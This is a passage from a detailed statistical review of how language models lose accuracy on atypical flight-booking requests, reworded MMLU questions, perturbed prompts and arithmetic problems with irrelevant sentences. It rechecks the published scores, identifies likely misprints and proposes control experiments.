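Mixtral's published CoT-partial scores also contain an error. They are 41.38% on regular questions, 39.85% on atypical ones and 40.15% overall, but with the usual 2,926 regular and 1,923 atypical questions, the first two scores give an overall accuracy of 40.77%. The other rows for the two CoT prompts add up correctly, so one of these three numbers is probably a misprint. If it is the overall score, the decline of 1.53 points is correct. If it is the regular score, the decline was 0.5 points, and if it is the atypical score, the decline was 3.1 points, about the same as with direct prompting.

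### Splitting the request into sub-questions

In the final version of the paper, Kohli and colleagues added least-to-most prompting, which breaks a problem into smaller problems and has the model solve them one after another, each in a new prompt. Because the number of prompts grows in proportion to the complexity of the request, they ran it on only 200 questions for each of four models. The intervals below are approximate 95% confidence intervals for the decline, calculated from the published accuracies assuming 112 regular and 88 atypical questions (88 regular and 112 atypical for Llama 3.1 70B).

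| Model | Regular | Atypical | Decline (points) | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 46.43% | 53.41% | −6.98 | −21 to 7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68.18% | 50.89% | 17.29 | 4 to 31 |
| Gemini Pro | 42.86% | 40.46% | 2.40 | −11 to 16 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 22.32% | 15.90% | 6.42 | −4 to 17 |

These changes are large, but the sample is too small to measure them precisely. Llama 3.1 70B's decline is more than four times what it was with direct prompting, and GPT-4 Turbo did better on atypical requests than on regular ones. Each decline has a standard error of between 5.5 and 7 points. For the three stronger models, that is about five times the standard error on the whole test. GPT-4 Turbo's original decline of 5.85 points would be smaller than its standard error on a sample this size.

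Even these intervals are probably slightly too narrow. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small benchmarks with known accuracies and checked how often the standard 95% interval contained the true value. With 100 questions, about the size of each of the two groups here, it did so 92.5% of the time.

Only Llama 3.1 70B's interval excludes zero, and its two scores are probably printed in the wrong columns. The test has so few questions that the size of each group can be worked out from the percentages. GPT-4 Turbo's scores fit 52 correct answers out of 112 regular questions and 47 out of 88 atypical ones, which gives 99 out of 200, exactly its published overall accuracy of 49.5%. Mixtral's scores fit the same split. Llama 3.1 70B's scores fit only if the group sizes are swapped, with 60 correct out of 88 regular questions and 57 out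 of 112 atypical ones.

About 60% of the whole test is regular, so a random sample of 200 should contain about 121 regular questions. A sample with 112 is unremarkable, but one with 88 would be very unlikely. Most likely, Llama 3.1 70B got 57 of 112 regular questions right and 60 of 88 atypical ones. In that case, its accuracy was 17.3 points higher on atypical requests than on regular ones, not 17.3 points lower. Kohli and colleagues could settle this by checking their records.

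In Gemini Pro's row, the overall accuracy of 41.90% is impossible with 200 questions, because each question is worth half a percentage point. The atypical score of 40.46% is also the same as its score with direct prompting, so someone may have copied it from the wrong row.

We can therefore learn almost nothing about unusual requests from the least-to-most prompting results. The changes in overall accuracy are large enough to take more seriously. GPT-4 Turbo dropped from 62% to 49.5%, and Mixtral dropped from 44% to 19.5%, which is no better than guessing. Splitting a request into parts clearly did not help these two models with flight booking. Kohli and colleagues conclude only that the test remains hard with this method.

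### Why the cause is unclear

Unlike the direct prompt, CoT-full and CoT-partial contain a solved question, show reasoning before the answer, and include unusual wishes in the solved question. Any of these differences could have narrowed the gap. A solved question might make the task clearer. Reasoning might make a model check each condition instead of picking a flight that most people would like. An example in which a flight is rejected for being too cheap might make a model more likely to accept that the next traveller wants an expensive one.

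Kohli and colleagues report that the decline was less pronounced with chain of thought but do not say which of the three was responsible.

An experimenter would need four prompts to separate these explanations. The example in each prompt would include either only ordinary wishes or unusual ones, and would show either the reasoning or just the answer. Kohli and colleagues tested only the example with unusual wishes and reasoning. The following table shows why that was not enough. It uses GPT-4 Turbo's declines with direct prompting and CoT-partial, rounded to 6 and 2 points, to show what each explanation would predict for the four prompts.

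| What narrows the gap | Ordinary wishes, answer only | Ordinary wishes, reasoning | Unusual wishes, answer only | Unusual wishes, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any solved question | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reasoning | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Unusual wishes in the example | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Reasoning about unusual wishes | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

All four explanations predict a 2-point decline in the last column, the only column anyone has measured on this test.

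The ordinary example would be easy to write by changing the request to a fare of at most $1,800, instead of at least $1,800, and to below-average emissions instead of above-average ones. The Emirates flight would no longer qualify, but it would meet all six conditions if its fare were changed to $1,700 and its emissions to 5% below average. The Lufthansa flight would still be wrong because of its emissions and its stop in Frankfurt. The two examples would have the same length, structure and correct answer.

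Each prompt would have to run on all 4,849 questions in the test. A four-point difference between two declines would then be about two standard errors if their errors are unrelated, and somewhat more if they are related, as they should be. With only 200 questions, it would be less than half a standard error. Using several examples of each kind would also be sensible, because a single example can help or hurt for reasons unrelated to its wishes, such as the mistake about Frankfurt.

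Even that experiment would not control for complexity, which probably differs between atypical and regular requests. Writing out the steps may help most with complicated requests, so reasoning could narrow the gap even if the models had no trouble with the unusual wishes themselves. Ruling this out would require pairs of atypical and regular requests matched for complexity.

### What the layover requests could show

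An easier check could use the existing questions, because the example includes wishes for high fares and high emissions but not for at least a certain number of layovers. If the content of the example narrowed the gap, layover requests should have benefited less than the other two. If reasoning narrowed it, all three should have benefited about equally. Anyone could sort the atypical requests by wish using the conditions shown on the project page. The check also requires the models' answers to individual questions, which a researcher could generate again for Llama 3.1 70B because it is free to download.

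Under the same rough assumptions as the earlier estimate of atypical questions, about 550 of the 1,923 atypical questions ask for a minimum number of layovers and contain neither of the other two wishes. If the example helped GPT-4 Turbo with the wishes it contained, and layover requests gained only as much as regular ones (3.1 points with CoT-partial), the other atypical requests must have gained about 8.3 points to produce the overall gain of 6.8. That difference of roughly five points would be about two standard errors if GPT-4 Turbo's answers under the two prompts had a correlation of 0.5, and fewer after allowing for repeated requests. So the check could detect a large effect of the example's content but would probably miss a moderate one.

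A clearly smaller gain on layover requests would be good evidence that the wishes in the example mattered, but an equal gain would be harder to interpret. An example in which a traveller insists on an expensive, polluting flight may lead the model to take the next traveller's request for two layovers literally.

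## Reworded exam questions: the size of the loss across recent models

The flight-booking test covered only nine models, and four of them scored barely above chance or below it. Kostić and colleagues tested 23 mostly newer models on 15,858 questions from MMLU, the four-option exam. Their results are enough to show how the loss changes as accuracy rises. The questions are unusual only in their wording, and every model answered them without worked examples.

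Replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.72 points on average, and larger models lost more. The correlation between the loss and the logarithm of model size was 0.84, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship. The loss correlated even more strongly with accuracy on the original questions, at 0.94 across the 23 published results.

The table shows ten of the models. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracies, with a chance level of 25%.

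| Model | Original accuracy | Decline (points) | Share lost above chance | Log-odds decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.7% | 0.9 | – | – |
| Gemma 3 1B | 38.8% | 2.7 | 19.6% | 0.26 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.2% | 5.7 | 17.7% | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 8.1 | 21.4% | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0% | 9.7 | 23.7% | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 69.6% | 10.2 | 22.9% | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.5% | 9.5 | 18.4% | 0.54 |
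| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4% | 9.3 | 16.8% | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-235B | 85.5% | 9.4 | 15.5% | 0.67 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 86.1% | 9.7 | 15.9% | 0.70 |

Llama 3.2 1B could lose almost no accuracy because it started at the level of guessing. As accuracy increases, the loss rises steeply to 9.7 points at 66% accuracy, then levels off. Of the 14 models above 66%, 12 lost between 8 and 10 points. The high correlations between accuracy and loss therefore come mostly from the weakest models. Among the 18 models above 60%, the correlation is only 0.44.

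Whether larger models appear more fragile depends on how the loss is measured. The correlation of 0.84 suggests that they are. But Qwen3-4B lost about 24% of its above-chance accuracy, while Qwen3-235B, a model from the same family with nearly 60 times as many parameters, lost about 16%. That difference is about six standard errors, too large to be explained by luck. On the log-odds scale, the larger model looks more fragile, with a decline of 0.67 compared with 0.52 for the smaller one.

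### Larger models lost less on two other tests

Kostić and colleagues reworded two other tests in the same way. In SQuAD, the model has to find the answer to each question in a Wikipedia passage. In AMEGA, it answers open questions about 20 clinical cases written by physicians, and another language model marks the answers out of 50 points against medical guidelines.

Larger models tended to lose less on both tests when synonyms replaced the original words. The correlation between model size and loss was −0.47 on SQuAD and −0.67 on AMEGA. Gemma 3 270M, the smallest model, lost 4.0 of its 15.7 points on AMEGA, while Qwen3-235B lost 0.3 of its 37.3. On SQuAD, Qwen3-4B's score for overlap with the correct answer fell by 4.4 points and Qwen3-235B's by 1.9.

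These tests differ from MMLU in two ways that could explain the reversal. Neither is multiple-choice, so a weak model's score doesn't depend on lucky guesses and can fall further. On SQuAD, the researchers also told the rewriting model to leave the answer in the passage unchanged, whereas the MMLU answers were reworded.

### How spoiled questions would affect the scores

The Maslow question described earlier had other reworded options besides "Ladder of necessities". "Expectancy-value", the name of another theory of motivation, became "Anticipation-benefit", and "Goal-setting" became "Objective-establishing". A Llama model chose the synonyms. Kostić and colleagues had instructed it to preserve specialist terms, but it did not do so here.

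Suppose changes like these spoil a share s of the questions, so that a model that knew the answer can now only guess. A model that knew a fraction k of the answers now knows only (1 − s)k. With chance level c, its accuracy before and after is:

p₁ = c + (1 − c)k

p₂ = c + (1 − c)(1 − s)k

Subtracting the second from the first gives:

p₁ − p₂ = s(1 − c)k = s(p₁ − c)

The loss is proportional to accuracy above chance, so stronger models lose more points. This happens even though rewording spoils the same questions for every model and no model is more sensitive to rewording than another.

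This rule fits the results fairly well. If we leave out the two models at or below the guessing level, the best-fitting value of s is 17.6%. The predicted loss is then 2.4 points for Gemma 3 1B, which lost 2.7, and 9.1 points for Gemma 3 27B, which lost 9.5. The worst prediction is for Qwen3-4B, which lost 2.5 points more than predicted.

Spoiled questions would also explain why the log-odds decline grows with accuracy. Under the same assumptions, that decline is:

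ln(1 + s / ((1 − s)(1 − k)))

As k approaches 1, the denominator shrinks and the decline grows without limit. Even a perfect model can't score above the ceiling set by the spoiled questions, and on the log-odds scale, falling from near perfection to that ceiling is a huge drop. With s at 17.6%, the formula gives declines of 0.32 for Gemma 3 4B and 0.74 for Qwen3-235B, compared with actual declines of 0.32 and 0.67. The log-odds measure is therefore a poor guide to fragility on any test where rewording may have ruined some of the questions.

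The fit does not prove that 17.6% of the questions are spoiled. Anything that removed the same share of every model's knowledge would produce the same numbers, and this could happen if all the models really do depend equally on familiar words. The rule also assumes that a question is equally likely to be spoiled whether or not a model knows the answer.

However, all eight models that scored 80% or more lost less than the rule predicts, and six of the seven between 58% and 70% lost more. If spoiled questions reduced every model's knowledge by the same share, that share could be at most 14.7%, the smallest loss observed (Gemini 2.5 Flash). Even with a reduction that large, Qwen3-4B lost about another tenth of its remaining knowledge, while Qwen3-235B lost almost nothing more. Any remaining fragility after allowing for spoiled questions therefore appears to be greatest in the mid-scoring models.

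People who know the subjects could settle how many questions are spoiled by answering both versions, as people did for the altered riddles.

### When the answer options keep their wording

If new words in the options cause much of the loss, the loss should shrink when only the question changes. Kostić and colleagues' reordered questions come close to testing this, since the options in the Maslow example are unchanged. On the reordered questions, the same 23 models lost only 1.64 points on average. Larger models again lost more points, but every model above 80% accuracy lost 3% to 4% of its above-chance accuracy, compared with about 6% for Llama 3.1 8B.

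*Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations* (Cohen-Inger, Elisha and colleagues, 2025) rephrased MMLU questions with synonyms, reordering and distracting phrases but kept the answer options identical. Accuracy fell by about 2% on average. An older experiment, *MMLU-SR* (2024), replaced terms in the questions and the answers separately. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 77.1% to 71.0% when terms in the questions were replaced, and to 65.5% when terms in the answers were replaced.

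Cohen-Inger and colleagues still found a larger loss in larger models. In their fitted curve, the loss rises from 1.3% for a model with one billion parameters to 3.3% for one with 27 billion. Faulty rephrasings can't account for much of this, because an automatic check found faults in only 1% to 2% of them and the researchers corrected those. But, as the researchers suggest, weak models may have scored too low for a loss to show.

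Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, report an almost perfect relationship of this kind. They gave eight models about 20 rewordings of each problem and counted a correct answer as lost if any rewording broke it, and a wrong answer as gained if any rewording fixed it. Losses minus gains had a correlation of 0.98 with original accuracy. Much of that is arithmetic, because the quantity equals:

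2 × original accuracy − best case − worst case

The best case counts questions that a model answers correctly in at least one wording, and the worst case counts those it answers correctly in every wording. On MMLU, the best case was between 90% and 97% for all eight models, so original accuracy largely determines the result. The strongest model, GPT-OSS-20B, lost 71% of its correct answers on MMLU, and the much weaker Mistral 7B lost 74%.

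### Brittlebench: the weakest model lost the most

A larger experiment from the company Meta points the other way. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, disturbed the prompts of six multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, in four ways:

- damaging words, for example with typos or extra spaces
- padding the prompt with quotation marks, spaces or blank lines
- adding text, such as a persona or an emotional appeal
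- paraphrasing the question

The average loss in the table is each model's mean loss across four variants, the most harmful one of each kind. The last column shows the loss on one paraphrase that changes the vocabulary, the closest match to the synonyms in the previous experiment. A negative number is a gain.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Average loss (points) | Damaged words | Padding | Added text | Synonym paraphrase |
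|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 3.57 | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 2.58 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 5.13 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 4.83 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 5.72 | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | −1.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 11.45 | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | −2.73 |

Llama 3.1 8B lost twice as many points as the larger Llama model and more than four times as many as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. It lost the most even though it started with the lowest accuracy. The difference would be even larger as a share of each model's accuracy above chance.

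However, most of that loss comes from padding and added text. Adding five quotation marks to each end of the prompt cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 43.5% to 21.9%, which is below chance. The scoring program read only what the models put inside a required tag, and Llama probably often failed to answer in that form. That is a weakness in a product, but it is little evidence that Llama misunderstood the questions. *LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) tested typos on models of up to 14 billion parameters and found no clear link between size and robustness.

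Seven of the eight models lost less than a point when the question was paraphrased with new vocabulary, and two of them improved. Models of similar strength had lost 8 to 10 points on the MMLU synonyms. Romanou and colleagues paraphrased only the question, and three human experts gave a 4 or 5 out of 5 to about 98% of the paraphrases they checked. This fits the idea that altered or spoiled answers caused much of the earlier loss. The loss may also have been smaller because five of the six tests were not MMLU, because the models were free to reason before answering, or because GPT-4o's paraphrases made some questions clearer.

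GPT-5 is the exception, with a loss of 4.83 points. But it lost at least 3.5 points from every disturbance except padding. That includes spaces around punctuation marks, which lowered no other model's score by more than 1.1 points. Such a uniform loss may come from something other than the wording, such as an unusually good run on the original questions.

### Splitting the variation in two

An average loss in accuracy hides changes in individual answers that cancel out. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models across paraphrases. Overall accuracy usually changed only modestly, but for some models the answers to more than 23% of questions switched between right and wrong. Romanou and colleagues measure this instability by splitting the variation in a model's results into two parts.

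Let Y be 1 if the model answers a particular version of a question correctly and 0 if it does not. The split is:

variance of Y = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The first part is item difficulty, a model's tendency to get some questions right and others wrong regardless of wording. The second is prompt sensitivity, how much the model's answers to the same question change between versions. The brittleness score is prompt sensitivity divided by the total.

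For example, a model might answer two questions in four versions each, getting the first right every time and the second right twice. Its overall accuracy is 75%, so the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. Its accuracies on the two questions are 1 and 0.5, so the variance between questions is 0.0625. The variance within the first question is 0 and within the second is 0.25, for an average of 0.125. The brittleness score is 0.125 / 0.1875, or two thirds.

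Prompt sensitivity made up roughly half of the variance for most open-weight models. It was lower for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, though still over a quarter. The score doesn't measure whether accuracy rose or fell, because an answer that changes from wrong to right counts as much as the reverse. It also depends on which prompt changes the researchers choose, and harsher changes would raise it for every model.

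Guessing also raises the score. A model that made a new guess each time would have the same expected accuracy on every question, so nearly all of its variance would be within questions. A weak model can therefore score high because it is guessing, not because it is sensitive to the wording.

### Solved examples and reasoning

Romanou and colleagues also tested six downloadable models with solved questions in the prompt, which did not reliably reduce their losses. Qwen3 32B lost 7.5 points to typos without the examples and 18.3 with them. Llama 3.3 70B's loss shrank slightly, from 7.5 points to 6.2, and its ordinary accuracy rose. Llama 3.1 8B's loss from typos shrank from 9.3 points to 5.9, but only because the examples lowered its ordinary accuracy from 43% to 33%. Mixtral's apparent improvement on the flight-booking test also came from lower ordinary accuracy.

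With the synonym paraphrase, all six models did worse relative to their ordinary accuracy when the prompt contained examples than when it did not. Llama 3.1 70B went from a gain of 1.9 points without examples to a loss of 3.8 with them. The researchers did not compare paraphrased examples with ordinary ones, so these results can't show whether it matters that the examples include the paraphrase.

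The test of chain-of-thought prompting covered only Claude Opus 4.5, on questions with typos, missing small words and extra spaces. These changes lowered accuracy by 2.79 points without chain-of-thought prompting (from 92.00% to 89.21%) and by 2.38 points with it (from 93.02% to 90.64%). The difference between the two losses was small but statistically significant.

Reasoning's effect on the loss looks even smaller when error rates are compared. Disturbed wording raised the error rate by about a third both without reasoning (from 8.0% to 10.8%) and with it (from 7.0% to 9.4%), although reasoning made the model more accurate on every kind of prompt. GPT-5, acting as a judge, rated the written reasoning about two points lower out of 100 when the prompt was disturbed, so the disturbance affected the reasoning as well as the final answers.

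### Questions that describe things indirectly

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) used a harsher kind of rewording. GPT-4o rewrote about 100 MMLU questions to describe key people, things or ideas through a related fact or event rather than name them. For example, a question might refer to "the president who issued the Emancipation Proclamation" instead of Abraham Lincoln. This may add a step, because the model has to work out who or what the question refers to before it can answer.

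| Model | Original | Indirect | Decline (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3% | 68.8% | 14.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.1% | 62.5% | 14.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 61.5% | 6.2 |
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 59.4% | −0.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.9% | 49.0% | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 26.0% | 3.2 |

The two strongest models lost the most, and GPT-4o lost nothing. Reddy M and Karmakar see the large losses as a sign that models had memorised exam questions from the internet. But the test had so few questions that the difference between the declines of Qwen3-235B and GPT-4o is only about 1.7 standard errors, if their errors are unrelated. DeepSeek-R1 scored barely above chance even on the original questions, which suggests a fault in how the experiment collected the model's answers.

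GPT-4o's result is also doubtful. The paper gives average accuracy both by model and by subject, and the two sets of figures should have the same overall average. They do for the indirect questions, at 54.5%, but for the original questions the average is 61.5% by model and 66.0% by subject.

The problem is probably in the original scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the only percentages that don't match a whole number of correct answers out of 96. If the subject figures are right, the models together gave 380 correct answers to the original questions. The other four models account for 247 of those, which leaves 133 out of 192 for the two GPT-4o models, an average of 69%. Their average on the indirect questions was 54%.

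On that reading, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini lost about 15 points on average, slightly more than Qwen3-235B. They would have lost about a third of their accuracy above chance, compared with a quarter for Qwen3-235B.

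## Arithmetic problems with an irrelevant sentence: a loss that worked examples did not remove

Rewording an exam question can make the question itself faulty, so any loss of accuracy is hard to interpret. Adding an irrelevant sentence to an arithmetic problem is less risky because the original words stay and the answer doesn't change. The model also has to produce a number instead of picking one of four options, so guesses are almost never right, and the share of above-chance accuracy lost is effectively the share of total accuracy lost.

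Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of whom worked at Apple, published a widely cited test of this kind in October 2024. All their main results come from prompts containing eight worked examples with reasoning. The results therefore show how much accuracy models lost despite chain-of-thought prompting, but not whether they would have lost more without it.

### From school problems to templates

The test started with 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of over 8,000 school arithmetic problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned each problem into a template by replacing names and numbers with blanks. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, reprint one about a cook who peels N₁ shrimps a minute and sautés N₂ shrimps in T minutes. The question is how long S shrimps will take, and the answer is:

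S/N₁ + (S/N₂) × T

The template also requires that N₁ and N₂ both divide S. If the cook peels 6 shrimps a minute, sautés 30 in 10 minutes and has 120 to prepare, the peeling takes 20 minutes and the sautéing takes 40.

Mirzadeh and colleagues filled in each template 50 times to make the 5,000 problems in the GSM-Symbolic set. For a second set, GSM-NoOp (a "no-op" is a programming instruction that does nothing), they added a statement to the templates that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

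The kiwi problem described earlier comes from GSM-NoOp. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both calculated Sunday's 88 kiwis, then subtracted the five small ones. Their arithmetic was right, but the problem didn't require that subtraction.

A stronger OpenAI model, o1-preview, made a similar mistake with a shopping list. Liam buys 24 erasers at $6.75 each, 10 notebooks at $11 each and a ream of paper at $19, for a total of $291. The problem also includes the irrelevant remark that prices were 10% lower last year. The question is what Liam should pay now, but o1-preview subtracted 10% and answered $261.90.

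Another printed example is less clear. It asks how much more ten loaves at $9 each cost than ten muffins at $3 each "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The intended answer is $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39. The word "if" suggests that the donation matters, and some people might leave those items out too. Mirzadeh and colleagues give no human scores, so it is unclear how much of the loss comes from ambiguous wording.

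### The loss grew with accuracy, then shrank

The last three columns are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | With irrelevant sentence | Decline (points) | Share lost | Log-odds decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 8.2% | 4.7% | 3.5 | 42.7% | 0.59 |
| Mistral 7B | 41.1% | 16.2% | 24.9 | 60.6% | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.6% | 18.6% | 56.0 | 75.1% | 2.55 |
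| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% | 62.7 | 77.7% | 2.95 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3% | 30.0% | 58.3 | 66.0% | 2.87 |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.7% | 54.1% | 37.6 | 41.0% | 2.24 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% | 31.8 | 33.5% | 2.39 |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% | 28.5 | 30.2% | 2.18 |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% | 15.3 | 16.5% | 1.31 |

By all three measures, the pattern is roughly the same here. The loss is small for the weakest model, largest for models with an ordinary accuracy of about 75% to 88%, and smaller again for the strongest. On the flight-booking and exam tests, which model looked more fragile often depended on the measure.

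Among the top models, accuracy on ordinary problems is a poor guide to how much a model loses when a problem includes an irrelevant sentence. GPT-4o mini scored only 3.4 points higher than Gemma 2 27B on ordinary problems but 24 points higher when there was an irrelevant sentence. o1-preview scored slightly lower than GPT-4o on ordinary problems but lost half as many points. Its training to reason at length before answering may explain the smaller loss, but o1-mini had that training too and lost nearly as much as GPT-4o.

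Mirzadeh and colleagues remark that newer models declined more than older ones. Measured in percentage points, this is true of some model families. Phi-2 lost 30 points and its successor Phi-3-mini lost 63, while Gemma 7B lost 17 and Gemma 2 9B lost 57. But the newer models started with about two to three times the accuracy of the older ones. As a share of starting accuracy, the loss rose only from 73% to 78% in the first pair and from 66% to 72% in the second. The remark also doesn't fit o1-preview, which was one of the newest models tested and had one of the smallest losses.

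The paper's best-known figure, a drop of "up to 65%", is in percentage points and uses a different baseline, the full GSM8K test. Phi-3-mini scored 83.7% on that test and 18.0% on GSM-NoOp, a difference of 65.7 points. The model had already lost about three of those points on GSM-Symbolic, which has no added irrelevant sentences.

### Irrelevant sentences and extra steps

The harder versions of the same problems help to show whether models lose accuracy because a problem is odd or because it is difficult. These versions add one or two clauses that the solver needs, as in the phone-call example. GPT-4o scored 88.0% with two such clauses and 63.1% with an irrelevant sentence. Gemma 2 27B scored 63.4% and 30.0%, respectively. Mistral 7B scored lower on the harder problems (5.5%) than on those with an irrelevant sentence (16.2%).

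This split holds for almost the whole test. Every model with an ordinary accuracy of 50% or less did worse on the harder problems than on those with an irrelevant sentence, and every model above 70% showed the opposite pattern, apart from one doubtful row in the results. The weaker models apparently couldn't manage the extra steps, while the stronger ones could but were more likely to add an unnecessary step.

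The doubtful row is for the base version of Llama 3 8B, before Meta trained it to follow instructions. It has the same scores as the instruction-trained version on GSM-Symbolic (74.6%) and GSM-NoOp (18.6%), although the base version scored 55.8% on GSM8K and the instruction-trained version scored 76.0%. Two different models are unlikely to get identical averages over thousands of problems. The shared scores probably belong to the instruction-trained version, because its GSM8K score is much closer to 74.6%.

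Four other pairs of models have identical GSM-Symbolic scores, and two of those pairs also have identical GSM-NoOp scores. The table of 25 models therefore seems to contain at most 20 separate results for ordinary accuracy. The repeats don't change the overall pattern, but counting them separately would overstate the evidence for it.

### The statistical criticism concerns a different result

Most of the statistical debate is about the paper's other main finding, that accuracy falls when only the names and numbers change. Phi-3-mini, for example, scored 85.0% on the 100 original problems and 80.7% on the 5,000 new ones. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared the scores on the 50 sets of new problems with the original score and found a significant difference for most models. Their test treated the original score as exact.

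Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models*, objected that both sets of problems should count as samples. This matters because a score based on 100 problems is imprecise. For Phi-3-mini, the standard error of the original score alone is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100), or 3.6 points, and the drop is only 4.3 points.

In reply, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results would not be significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They imagine a pupil taking a test of ten primary-school questions and ten secondary-school questions, who can answer all of the first ten and none of the others. If each answer were a coin toss, the pupil's score would have a variance of 20 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5, but the pupil would score ten every time. Similarly, they argue, a model that really understands a problem should solve every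 version in which only the names differ, and Gemma 2 9B did not. This is a fair point about consistency, but it doesn't show that average accuracy fell.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and used a regression that allowed each problem its own difficulty. The change in accuracy was significant for 8 of the 20 models, before correction for multiple tests. About one significant result would be expected by chance, so the effect is probably real for some models but much less general than the original paper implied.

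They also found that the new problems contain larger numbers. After they adjusted for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models. Mirzadeh and colleagues had argued that arithmetic was not the cause, partly because 98.3% of the equations that Gemma 2 9B wrote for the new problems were correct, compared with 98.9% for GSM8K.

Długosz and colleagues left out the problems with irrelevant sentences, and neither criticism explains the losses on them. GSM-Symbolic and GSM-NoOp both fill the same kind of template with new numbers, so larger numbers can't account for a 30-point gap between them. Chance can't account for it either. In the worst case, a model would get all 50 versions of a problem right or all 50 wrong, so the test would amount to only 100 problems. Even then, GPT-4o's decline would be six standard errors from zero and o1-preview's three. Only Gemma 2B's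 3.5-point decline could easily be chance. The difference between Phi-3-mini's decline and GPT-4o's would still be about four standard errors, so the stronger model's smaller loss is real too.

### Two changes to the worked examples

The standard GSM8K prompt has eight solved problems, which Długosz and colleagues print in full. In the last one, Olivia has $23, buys five bagels at $3 each and has $8 left. Each of the eight solutions uses every number in its problem. A model that picked up this pattern would try to use the number of small kiwis in its calculation.

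Mirzadeh and colleagues therefore tried two other sets of examples. The first consisted of eight solved versions of the same question, with different numbers and no irrelevant sentence, so the model only had to repeat the method. In their main comparison, accuracy stayed within one standard deviation (about four points for Llama 3 8B) of its earlier level. Some models with much lower accuracy on ordinary problems did far better with these examples.

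The paper calls the improvement notable but doesn't explain it. The weaker models may have copied the method from the examples and put in the new numbers. A model that did this would ignore the irrelevant sentence and get the right answer without checking whether the sentence mattered.

The second set of examples came from eight other GSM-NoOp problems, so each contained an irrelevant sentence that the correct solution ignores. This directly tests whether examples of ignoring an irrelevant sentence reduce the loss. Llama 3 8B's accuracy stayed the same and Phi-3's fell slightly.

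On the flight-booking test, by contrast, the loss shrank in all five models when the prompt contained an example with reasoning and two unusual wishes. Examples may help more there because a model that has seen a traveller insist on an expensive ticket can handle a minimum price in the next request the same way. In the arithmetic problems, a model that has seen a remark about small kiwis still has to work out which sentence in the next problem is irrelevant, if any.

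Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that examples in the prompt cannot fix the problem. That is too strong, because some of the weaker models improved, and the paper names only two models, neither of them large, that were given examples with irrelevant sentences. Earlier experiments that put irrelevant facts in the examples had more success. Every prompt Mirzadeh and colleagues used kept the reasoning in its examples, so their experiment can't show what the reasoning contributed.

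### A rebuilt test with and without reasoning

Qu and Gomes (2026) make that comparison in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*. Mirzadeh and colleagues never released GSM-NoOp, so Qu and Gomes had Claude Opus 4.7 propose three new irrelevant sentences for each GSM-Symbolic template, then picked one. They gave the model no worked examples and told it either to answer directly or to think step by step.

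| Model and prompt | Ordinary accuracy | With irrelevant sentence | Decline (points) | Share lost | Log-odds decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, direct | 24.1% | 14.0% | 10.1 | 42% | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, step by step | 95.0% | 78.0% | 17.0 | 18% | 1.68 |
| Gemma 2 9B, direct | 12.5% | 6.2% | 6.3 | 50% | 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 9B, step by step | 85.9% | 55.6% | 30.3 | 35% | 1.58 |

Step-by-step reasoning made both models far more accurate on problems with and without the irrelevant sentence. Whether it reduced the loss depends on the measure. With reasoning, both models lost a smaller share of their accuracy but more percentage points, and their loss was also larger on the log-odds scale. A third model, Qwen 2.5 14B, also lost more percentage points with reasoning (15.6, compared with 7.9 without it).

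Gemma 2 9B lost 57 points in the original experiment and only 30 in this one. The new sentences may be less misleading, or the eight worked examples in the original prompt may have increased the loss by using every number. The two experiments differ in both respects, so they can't show which difference mattered.

Qu and Gomes also added other kinds of clause to the same problems. Llama 3.3 70B, reasoning step by step, scored:

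- 94.1% with a neutral clause that contained no number
- 91.2% with a clause that required an extra step
- 89.8% with a neutral clause that contained the same number as the irrelevant sentence
- 78.0% with the irrelevant sentence itself

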